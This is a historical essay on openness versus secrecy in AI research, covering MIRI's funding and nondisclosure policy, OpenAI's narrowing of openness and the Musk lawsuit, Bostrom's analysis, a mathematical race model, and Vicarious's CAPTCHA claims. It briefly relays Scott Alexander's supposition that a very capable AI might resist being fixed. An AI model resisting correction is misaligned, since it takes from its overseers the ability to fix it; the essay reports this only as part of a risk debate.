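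Karnofsky had also become less insistent on feedback. Reading about the history of philanthropy, he found many cases of donors who seemed to have achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning well. He still valued trial and error and thought many of his allies gave it too little weight. His new views led him to advocate funding work on AI risk, but they did not settle whether MIRI's own research was any good.

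### Reviewing five pieces of mathematics

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, favouring work by its newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a reasoner might want to bet on a digit of pi that no computer has time to calculate. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

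Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Amodei) reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

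Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much MIRI's research could reduce the risk from AI, and how much progress it had made. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if someone built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the approach behind today's models. The reviewers found most of the mathematics nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy concluded that the total progress was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might make in one to three years.

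MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was correct, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against its work, since good research would have received them too. But bad research could be defended against any review of reasonable length in the same way. Open Philanthropy said it had found no compelling alternative, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

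Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy gave this much even though MIRI's research had not impressed the reviewers, because it thought its own assessment might be wrong. It noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also hoped to draw more researchers into a neglected field, and thought MIRI's newer work on machine learning might turn out better.

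Part of the grant rewarded MIRI for what it had already done. It had been writing in depth about how to give an AI the right goals since 2001, when few others were, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy said it could have justified anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude.

### One enthusiastic reader

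In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had expected to wait longer before giving MIRI so much.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for the large grant was a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

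Open Philanthropy concluded only that the institute's research had a small chance of being extremely valuable. One enthusiast among many unimpressed readers is better evidence for that conclusion than for the claim that the research is probably valuable. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

Logical induction was the only one of the five results in 2016 without an outside review. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so Dewey and Christiano reviewed it from a presentation. This result, which MIRI published later, did the most to change Open Philanthropy's mind.

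### Nondisclosure by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced a policy of nondisclosure by default for most of its research. It would usually publish a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. The policy covered a research programme MIRI had started in 2017. MIRI (2018) said only that it was writing software to test its ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights in training. It hoped this work would lead to AI that was easier to understand and control.

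Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, gave several reasons. MIRI thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and was in a hurry to prevent it. Writing papers and defending intuitions to a wide audience take time. This is a good reason to write fewer papers, but it doesn't require secrecy, since researchers in a hurry can post rough notes and ignore questions.

Soares also thought that MIRI's ideas were too unfinished to be of much use to others. He compared them to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could only describe it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced those pages to a few equations, and most scientists were better off waiting for the equations. But MIRI pointed out that Maxwell derived them by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notes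 secret, only someone on his own staff could have done what Maxwell did. MIRI acknowledged that it would lose some collaboration with outside researchers and considered this a real drawback.

MIRI justified secrecy more by the danger that its discoveries would help other people build more powerful AI. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks the highest and lowest values a result could have, so the user knows how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety discovery like that would be fine to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the invention of programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its results would resemble, so it was prepared to delay publication for a very long time.

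This concern is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ideas were too unfinished for anyone else to use, since notes that baffle other safety researchers would probably baffle an AI company's staff too. The concern and the claim could still both be right if somebody found a use for a confused idea years later, as MIRI feared.

The last main reason was that many of the researchers, Soares included, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. When MIRI held closed retreats or set aside rooms where everyone knew the discussion would stay private, they reported thinking more freely and more widely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues at once and consider its dangers only when somebody wanted to publish it. The evidence that privacy helped came from the researchers' own reports, and a session can feel more productive than it is.

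MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and to get useful criticism, and harder for donors to know whether its work was worth supporting. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. It did so in 2018 partly because money had become less scarce.

### Paying for research that nobody can read

A month later, an anonymous reviewer who compared AI safety charities every year tried to assess MIRI and found it had published almost nothing in 2018. The reviewer sympathised with the policy, because some safety research may be dangerous to publish and refusing to fund secret work rewards people for revealing hazards. But if donors pay whenever somebody says their work is important and has to be secret, they will end up paying charlatans. Researchers might also keep quiet because they have found nothing, because they enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or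 because they are doing something wrong.

A donor can learn a little from a group's decision to keep its research secret. Suppose she thinks the group is equally likely to be productive or unproductive, and that one in five productive groups would adopt secrecy, compared with two in five unproductive ones, which give up less by not publishing. When the group adopts it, she should lower the chance that it is productive from a half to a third. After that she learns nothing more from its silence, because both kinds of group publish nothing. MIRI's frankness about the drawbacks of its policy was somewhat reassuring, but a dishonest group could have listed the same drawbacks.

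The reviewer considered giving only to people of impeccable honesty whose moral code the donor understands and trusts, but did not think that MIRI or many other organisations met this standard. Alternatively, large donors could read the secret work and tell everyone else whether it deserved support. Open Philanthropy had done something similar with logical induction in 2016. This need not stop researchers from thinking freely, since the donor could read selected results afterwards without sitting in on private discussions.

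Qualified reviewers were hard to find because the few people with the right background tended to have ties to MIRI or to AI companies. Even when Open Philanthropy could read nearly everything, Dewey's 100 hours of review and the eight outside reviewers had left it unsure of its judgment. It had asked for recent papers partly to avoid reviewing any that Christiano, the best-qualified reader, had worked on with MIRI. By 2018 he worked at OpenAI, which made him an awkward choice if MIRI was afraid of helping companies build more powerful AI.

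Donors can also judge a group by its past work. MIRI's early warnings about AI and its work on logical induction were public, and it described the secret research as a new approach to the same kind of problem. But the new programme depended much more on engineers and software, and success in pure mathematics is only a rough guide to success in that kind of work. A record also goes out of date, because after five years of secrecy a donor would be relying on work by people who might have left.

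Later disclosure worked well for logical induction. A donor who gives repeatedly can fund a secret project for two or three years and then ask what came of it before giving more, but she can't get the first grant back. A group also has more reason to reveal its successes than its failures, and it may neglect to reveal anything. The reviewer knew of a result that MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010, had apparently never released since, and had perhaps forgotten.

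### What became of the secret research

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional donor, made another grant in February 2019, three months after the policy became public. Money added that November brought the grant to $2,652,500 over two years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains in a few sentences that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. It includes no assessment of the secret research. A grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020. The two grants totalled about $10.4 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given in 2016 and 2017, when it could read most of the work it was funding.

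MIRI's papers had never been the main reason for funding it. Open Philanthropy had supported MIRI in 2016 for its early influence, its unusual point of view and the chance that the reviewers were wrong, and secrecy changed none of these. Other donors also kept giving. MIRI had expected fundraising to become harder, but according to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its finances were good enough by the end of that year to skip its winter fundraiser.

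MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than the institute had expected on the research programme it described in 2018. MIRI was scaling that work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) added that some of the theories might survive in a different form, and that most of MIRI's other research, like the 2018 programme, was secret by default. MIRI still published some mathematics that year, including Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*.

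A charlatan would have been unlikely to admit this. Nobody outside MIRI could have contradicted a more cheerful report, and MIRI had just received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy. The admission is a good reason to trust MIRI's honesty, but it came about three years after the programme began, and donors learned how the research had gone without being able to see why. An outsider could not tell whether the ideas were bad or just harder to develop than MIRI had hoped. Other researchers could not learn which approaches to avoid, and nobody could check whether the results would have been dangerous to publish.

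In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI aimed only to make progress on the core technical problems, not to influence the wider field. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) largely reversed this. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, because MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical skills could make it. Donors could at least read what MIRI now wrote for the public, but they still had to guess whether it would change what governments did.

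## OpenAI's promise of openness and how it was narrowed, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, a non-profit much richer than MIRI, made openness part of its name while MIRI was moving towards secrecy. OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would work for everyone's benefit and share what they found. Within a month, some of them had privately agreed to share less as they got closer to AGI.

### What the founders said in public

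OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole and had no need to make money. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. But it did not require researchers to publish, commit to releasing any particular system, or say how long the policy would last.

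Sam Altman, who chaired OpenAI with the entrepreneur Elon Musk, went much further in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said the result would be open source: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." When the interviewer asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs could together stop the occasional bad actor, much as Hibbard had argued in 2008.

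The original wording of OpenAI's launch statement is uncertain. The version now on OpenAI's website says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published in *MIT Technology Review* the day after the launch, quotes the same sentence as ending "as is possible safely". The word "safely" would have left room to withhold a dangerous system. It isn't clear why the two versions differ.

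The statement also said that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) revealed that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk had urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

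Altman's private emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, suggest another motive for founding OpenAI. In the first, from May 2015, he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That aim conflicts with publishing everything, because Google could read OpenAI's papers too.

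### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander published his essay six days after the launch. In it, he imagines powerful people in the 1920s who worry about one country getting the atomic bomb first. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from a Model T Ford engine, although a small mistake in building it destroys half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household.

Alexander thought Altman and Musk should worry more about Dr. Amoral than about Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil wants to use AI for bad ends, which he can do only if he can control it. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first and doesn't worry about whether his AI will do what he intends. His rival, Dr. Good, spends years on testing. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, so Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. Dr. Good would lose that lead by publishing his designs, because the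 most careless person with a big enough computer could then decide when to switch on the AI.

The argument depends on the assumptions that AI might go from weak to superhuman very quickly, in a "hard takeoff", and that a powerful AI would be hard to control. Google can fix a map program that sends drivers over a cliff, but a very capable AI might resist being fixed. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense if AI improved slowly and were easy to control. Even then, he doubted that the approach was worth much, because governments could break up an AI monopoly and software costs almost nothing to copy.

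Alexander's main evidence for a hard takeoff was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to people with spears, while people needed only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. But people with spears already had brains much like ours. Most later progress came from knowledge accumulated over many generations, which is a reason to expect that a clever machine would also need time to learn. AI has so far improved through a long series of systems that people could use and study. This looks more like his slow case, though it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

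### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, sent Alexander's essay to Musk. He warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The exchange appears in *Internal Tech Emails* (2026), a newsletter that reprints documents from court cases.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk without offering a counter-argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should "start being less open" as it came nearer to its goal. He said OpenAI's name was a commitment to spread the benefits of AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought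 sharing everything was right for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Musk answered "Yup", copying in Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to be open at first because it helped with hiring, and to close later for safety. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an organisation can gain from openness even if it doesn't value openness in principle. OpenAI's early papers and code were therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an AGI.

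By March 2016 an OpenAI researcher had told an interviewer that the organisation was "not obligated to share everything" and that its name was in that sense a misnomer, although sharing was the default. Attentive readers could therefore learn that OpenAI might withhold some of its work, but not that its leaders already expected to.

### The petition for transparent AI

In March 2016, Hibbard and Goertzel, who had defended open AGI in the years before OpenAI, started a petition with Baladis and two other colleagues. *Transparent AI* asked people to sign if they wanted advanced AI to be developed and used openly, and mentioned OpenAI as a promising recent example.

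The accompanying article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, repeated Hibbard's argument that more readers would find more flaws. It added that people in poor countries could adapt an open system to local needs without waiting for a company to find a way to profit from them. The petitioners also worried that internet companies, which already modelled their users to sell them products and political candidates, might use a conversational program to do this without the user noticing. They argued that people could resist such persuasion if they knew what an AI was for.

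Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected that the petition treated two kinds of openness as one. In a discussion that Hibbard had started, *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), she supported telling the public what AI is for and how it works. But she thought releasing the code of an advanced AI would be dangerous, since amateurs might run it before anyone had fixed the bugs. Addressing the worry about hidden persuasion seems to require only the first kind of openness, because someone can find out that a chatbot earns commission on the shoes it recommends without having its code.

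Hibbard replied to Alexander the next day in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could run it. He also thought the winner of the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, leaving little room for sudden improvement. In his view, governments could find and stop a secret project of that size if the public demanded transparency.

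The need for huge computers is a good reason to worry less about strangers downloading the code. But it also makes the code less useful for spreading power, since most people couldn't run it, and Hibbard himself expected a few large AIs to shape the world. The point about efficiency is weaker, because the first team to make something work has often done it wastefully, and a published design would let everyone look for a more efficient way.

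Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. Alexander does not answer this question in his essay. He assumes that the careful team is ahead and that it is in fact careful, but outsiders can't check either assumption if the team works in secret.

Goertzel gave a different reply on his blog, in *Transparent AGI* (2016). He accepted that, once a particular AGI exists, it might be safer in the hands of a small, well-meaning group. But he thought that developing an AGI openly would change what sort of AGI resulted, and that a diverse group with no product to sell would notice risks that a company might miss. If openness raised the chance of a disaster caused by malicious people from 2% to 6%, but lowered the chance of one caused by well-meaning or merely commercial developers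 from 20% to 12%, the total chance would fall from about 22% to 18%.

These figures are illustrative, and Goertzel offered no evidence about the real ones. He said he had no decisive argument for openness, but denied that his opponents had one for secrecy. He thought the better choice depended on what AGI would turn out to be like. If AGI needed only one simple trick, a trustworthy group might do well to keep the trick secret. If it needed years of work on many parts, the secrets would leak anyway as employees changed jobs.

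Some people had told Goertzel that big companies would buy anyone who made progress. He answered that they couldn't buy everyone, and that OpenAI's founders, for example, were already too rich to be bought. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023.

In August 2016, Krakovna proposed a compromise in *Clopen AI*, arguing that researchers need papers and data more than code, and that it is hard to reconstruct a working system from a paper. A developer could also publish the objective function, the code that defines the AI's goal, while withholding the code that achieves it, so that the public could check whether the goal was acceptable. This would work well for a program that follows a goal somebody wrote down, but it would reveal much less about a system trained to predict text, because that system's objective function does not specify how it will treat a user.

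### Bostrom's six kinds of openness

Nick Bostrom examined the question at much greater length in a paper on openness that he circulated in 2016 and published in 2017. He thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the near term. His views on the long-term effects varied across the six kinds of openness he distinguished.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's view of the long-term effects |
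|---|---|
| Source code | Could make the race to build advanced AI closer and more dangerous |
| Science | The same |
| Data | Similar to code, with added privacy concerns, though many data sets are useful for only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good, unless they reveal too much about other things |
| Capabilities | Mixed, because society can prepare better but rivals may race harder |
| Goals | Generally good, because rivals may trust the developer more |

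Bostrom's near-term argument is mostly economic. One person can use a program without taking it away from anyone else, so sharing it spreads the benefits cheaply. Companies may invest less in research if competitors can copy the results, but Bostrom thought they would still have several reasons to invest. For instance, a company can sell advice about software it gives away, and rivals need time to copy an idea. He concluded that a single developer sharing more of its basic research would probably speed up AI a little, and that this would probably be good in the near term despite worries about weapons and surveillance.

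Bostrom saw two long-term problems: getting a very powerful AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. He thought openness could make the first problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. If everyone has the same code, teams differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.

Suppose a team has a working AI but needs six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it has a two-year lead, but with a one-month lead it has to give up first place or skip the work. The size of the lead matters in the same way if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With many teams close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without the safety work.

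Bostrom agreed with Musk that a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will keep all the benefits of AI. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep each of them under control. He pointed out that competition among many humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same open code might also share the same flaw.

Openness could even help a tiny group win. In a footnote, Bostrom gives a simple model in which an AI requires k key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has each idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and has all k with probability p^k. A team of n people who share their ideas has each one with the higher probability q = 1 − e^(−nry), so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have all k.

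If a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding each idea, a team of ten has about a 63% chance. With three ideas still to find, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If other people have published two of the three, the team is only 6.6 times as likely, and ten competing lone researchers would have about as good a chance between them as the team. So openness could let a lone researcher build AGI if it is one insight away and computers are already fast enough, but it would favour those who are already rich and powerful if AGI mainly takes enormous computers.

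However, Bostrom thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to making AI more capable. A developer soon finds out if its program can't do something, but can fool itself for a long time about whether the program is safe. This is a reason to let outsiders study a system, though they may not need a copy to keep.

Bostrom also discussed the plan in Sutskever's email. A developer could be open while AGI is far away, when anything it publishes would spread before AGI is built anyway, and become secretive later. This captures the early benefits of openness and avoids much of the later danger. But people had wanted openness largely so that nobody could monopolise AGI, and a policy that the developer can reverse at the last moment doesn't guarantee that. The public had good reason to consider OpenAI's early openness useful in itself, but little reason to treat it as a promise about AGI.

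### Present people or all future generations

Bostrom's answer depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of people die each year. If a superintelligent AI could prevent most deaths, people alive today would gain a lot from getting it sooner, and openness may speed up its development.

Suppose openness brings such an AI forward by one year, saving 1% of the people now alive, but raises the chance that everyone dies by half a percentage point. People alive today would benefit on balance, since each gains about one percentage point in their chance of survival from the earlier AI and loses about half a point from the added risk. Someone who counts all future generations equally would reject the trade, because if humanity could last for millions of years, having AI one year earlier adds almost nothing compared with what extinction would destroy.

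People alive today might prefer openness for a second reason, which is that it could make the race to develop advanced AI closer, and a close race makes it more likely that nearly everyone gets a share of the world's future wealth. Someone who would be delighted with a millionth of that wealth has little to gain from a chance of owning half of it, so she would prefer the wider distribution. Bostrom did not think openness would much change when advanced AI arrived, so he gave more weight to its effect on the race.

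### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this worry about racing mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams are trying to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its final score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

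A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e now stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The safety levels below are equilibria, meaning that no team could do better by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. Any result above 1 counts as 1. The last two columns give the risk for two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, first when their capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, and then averaged over all possible capabilities.

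| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk at 1.2 and 1.0 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even its own | μ/(ne) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, c | c/(ne − e + 1) | 40% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's lead over the second team | 80% | 42% |

If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each has an even chance of winning when they choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%, but there is a 10% chance that its AI causes a disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster falls slightly, to about 49%, so it prefers to keep its safety at 1.

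If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the weaker one chooses 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.5. It has cut its safety because a rival might be close.

When both teams know everything, the stronger team can't keep its safety level at 0.6, because the weaker team could choose 0.3, score 0.7 and win. The weaker team would do this because, at maximum enmity, it prefers a small chance of its own success to any success by its rival. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which gives it a score of 1.0. The weaker team could match that only by choosing zero safety, which would make disaster certain. The stronger team wins, with an 80% risk of disaster.

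Knowing a rival's progress can also make a team safer. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4, the leader could see that it was far ahead and choose perfect safety, whereas a leader that knew only its own capability would choose a safety level of 0.9. But safety can't rise above perfect, so in this example the safety gained in races with a big lead doesn't fully offset the safety lost in close races. Bostrom cited the model for its conclusion that revealing capabilities can raise the risk even if it doesn't help rivals design an AI.

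Sharing code could also do harm by making the teams more equal. If it halves μ from 2 to 1, the average risk rises from 0% to 50% when teams know nobody's capabilities, and to 67% in the other two cases. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* similarly argued, without a mathematical model, that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a close competitor, and that OpenAI's published results would help create others who might care less about safety.

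### What the result depends on

The model overstates the benefit of secrecy because its safest case requires teams not to know even their own capability, and a team can't avoid knowing roughly how capable it is. The realistic comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The difference in risk is then much smaller (33% against 42%), and secrecy can even increase the risk. When μ and e are both 0.5, the average risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

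Enmity matters more. If e is 0, every team chooses perfect safety, whatever it knows about the others. With μ = 2 and everyone's capability known, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average risk from 42% to 23%. Enmity is fixed in the model, but openness might lower it. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to rush.

The teams in the model also choose their safety levels once and can't make agreements. Real teams could agree to slow down together, and each would want to see the others' progress to check that they were keeping the agreement. The model leaves out this use of the information. Its teams also know exactly how risky their choices are, which leaves no role for the outside critics who Bostrom and Hibbard hoped would find mistakes.

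Finally, in the model there is only one winner, and extra safety always slows a team down. If several companies release powerful AIs within weeks of each other, the danger depends on more than the safety of whichever came first. And if customers refuse to buy an AI that ignores their instructions, some safety work will help a company compete. The model is useful for showing how sensible teams could end up taking a risk that none of them wants, but not for deciding whether a developer should publish.

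### The charter

OpenAI gradually made its internal views on openness public. On an early mission page, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns.

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice to separate safety techniques from code and science. OpenAI first applied the idea prominently to its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

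To reduce the danger of a race, the charter also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. In the terms of the model, this is a promise of low enmity. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival's values were good enough, and a company with investors has a strong reason to decide that they are not.

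OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year to build AGI, and that later that year they and Musk decided to create a for-profit company. They couldn't agree on terms because Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board at first, and the job of chief executive. He left in February 2018.

A company that sells AI benefits from secrecy even when its research is harmless, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether OpenAI was withholding information for safety or for profit. Its early mission page had ruled out doing so for profit. By 2023 OpenAI was citing both competition and safety to explain why it would not disclose how it had built GPT-4.

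### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission and becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded within a week by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup". It argued that Musk had understood that the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI, and that the company was serving it by giving people access to its tools, including a free version with hundreds of millions of users.

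The email is good evidence against the charge that the founders had all agreed to give away an AGI's code, but weaker evidence against the charge that OpenAI became closed for Microsoft's benefit. Sutskever had proposed withholding the science because somebody might misuse it, and Musk's one-word reply doesn't show that he would have accepted secrecy for profit.

Musk dropped the first suit and filed another in federal court that August. By the time the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, it was mainly about money and control. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit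 status, the *Washington Examiner* reported.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that he had missed a three-year time limit and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments. The jury found for Microsoft on the same ground. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. According to the *Daily Journal*, she had earlier refused to end the case over the time limit because Musk's version of events would have put his claims within the three years.

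The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founding statement obliged it to share anything. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on any appeal by early December 2026, which would leave the verdict in place.

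## Results announced without code, and the outsiders who rebuilt them, 2013 to 2025

While OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to share AGI if they built it, other companies that hoped to build AGI already had working systems for narrower tasks. Some announced impressive results but kept the code private. Outsiders could still check some of these claims, and other groups usually had something similar within about six months.

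### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA video

Vicarious, a Californian start-up founded in 2010, wanted to reach human-level AI by imitating the brain. In October 2013, it announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type to show they are human (Vicarious, 2013). It reported success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. By the usual standard, a program has broken a CAPTCHA if it succeeds even 1% of the time, since it can keep trying. Vicarious also said its software needed very little data and computing power.

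The company released a video but no paper. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, co-founder Dileep George said that writing papers makes researchers think one year ahead, and he wanted to think further. His co-founder, Scott Phoenix, added that they didn't want to give spammers ideas. Luis von Ahn, who had helped invent the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it, and found it hard to tell how much this one improved on other work. Yann LeCun of New York University pointed out that other groups had published impressive vision results on shared tests so that people could compare them.

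A video can leave out failures, and even the claimed success rate was unclear. The press release gave 90% as a maximum, while Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* reported it as the founders' average and added that the software couldn't read the house numbers in Google's newest version. Vicarious could have established the rate without revealing its method by letting a journalist bring a thousand new CAPTCHAs and count how many the software solved. But testing the more interesting claim, that the software learned from very few examples, would have required outsiders to train it themselves.

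The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2017. According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and 57.1% of PayPal's, and it approached 90% only when the company tuned it to a single style. Inside Science reported that people get 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs right. The original claim was therefore defensible but easy to misread. The difference between the general and tuned results hardly matters to a website, which has a problem if software solves even 1% of its CAPTCHAs, but it matters a lot for judging whether Vicarious had found a general way to recognise letters. The paper had better evidence that the method was general. On one test of reading text in photographs, the model needed 1/300 as much training data as a rival method. It also kept working when the spacing between letters changed, which made ordinary neural networks less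 accurate.

Phoenix now said that Vicarious had waited so that websites could update their tests (The World, *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online*, 2017). The delay may have helped a little, but others published their methods in the meantime. By April 2014, a Google team had reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest reCAPTCHAs and described its method in detail in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013). *The End is Nigh* (Aigrain and Mitchell, 2014) covered solving text CAPTCHAs in general. After that, publishing Vicarious's method would probably have added little risk, though it might have helped a spammer who had few examples to train on.

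The code that Vicarious finally released, *Reference implementation of Recursive Cortical Network (RCN)*, recognises handwritten digits with about 97.7% accuracy after training on 1,000 of them, but it does not solve CAPTCHAs. An outsider can use it to check that the method learns from few examples, but would have to write the rest of the code to confirm the CAPTCHA result that made the company famous.

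### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero from the paper

DeepMind published much more about its Go programs. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a successor that started with only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The system plays against itself, searching before every move, and then trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats for millions of games.

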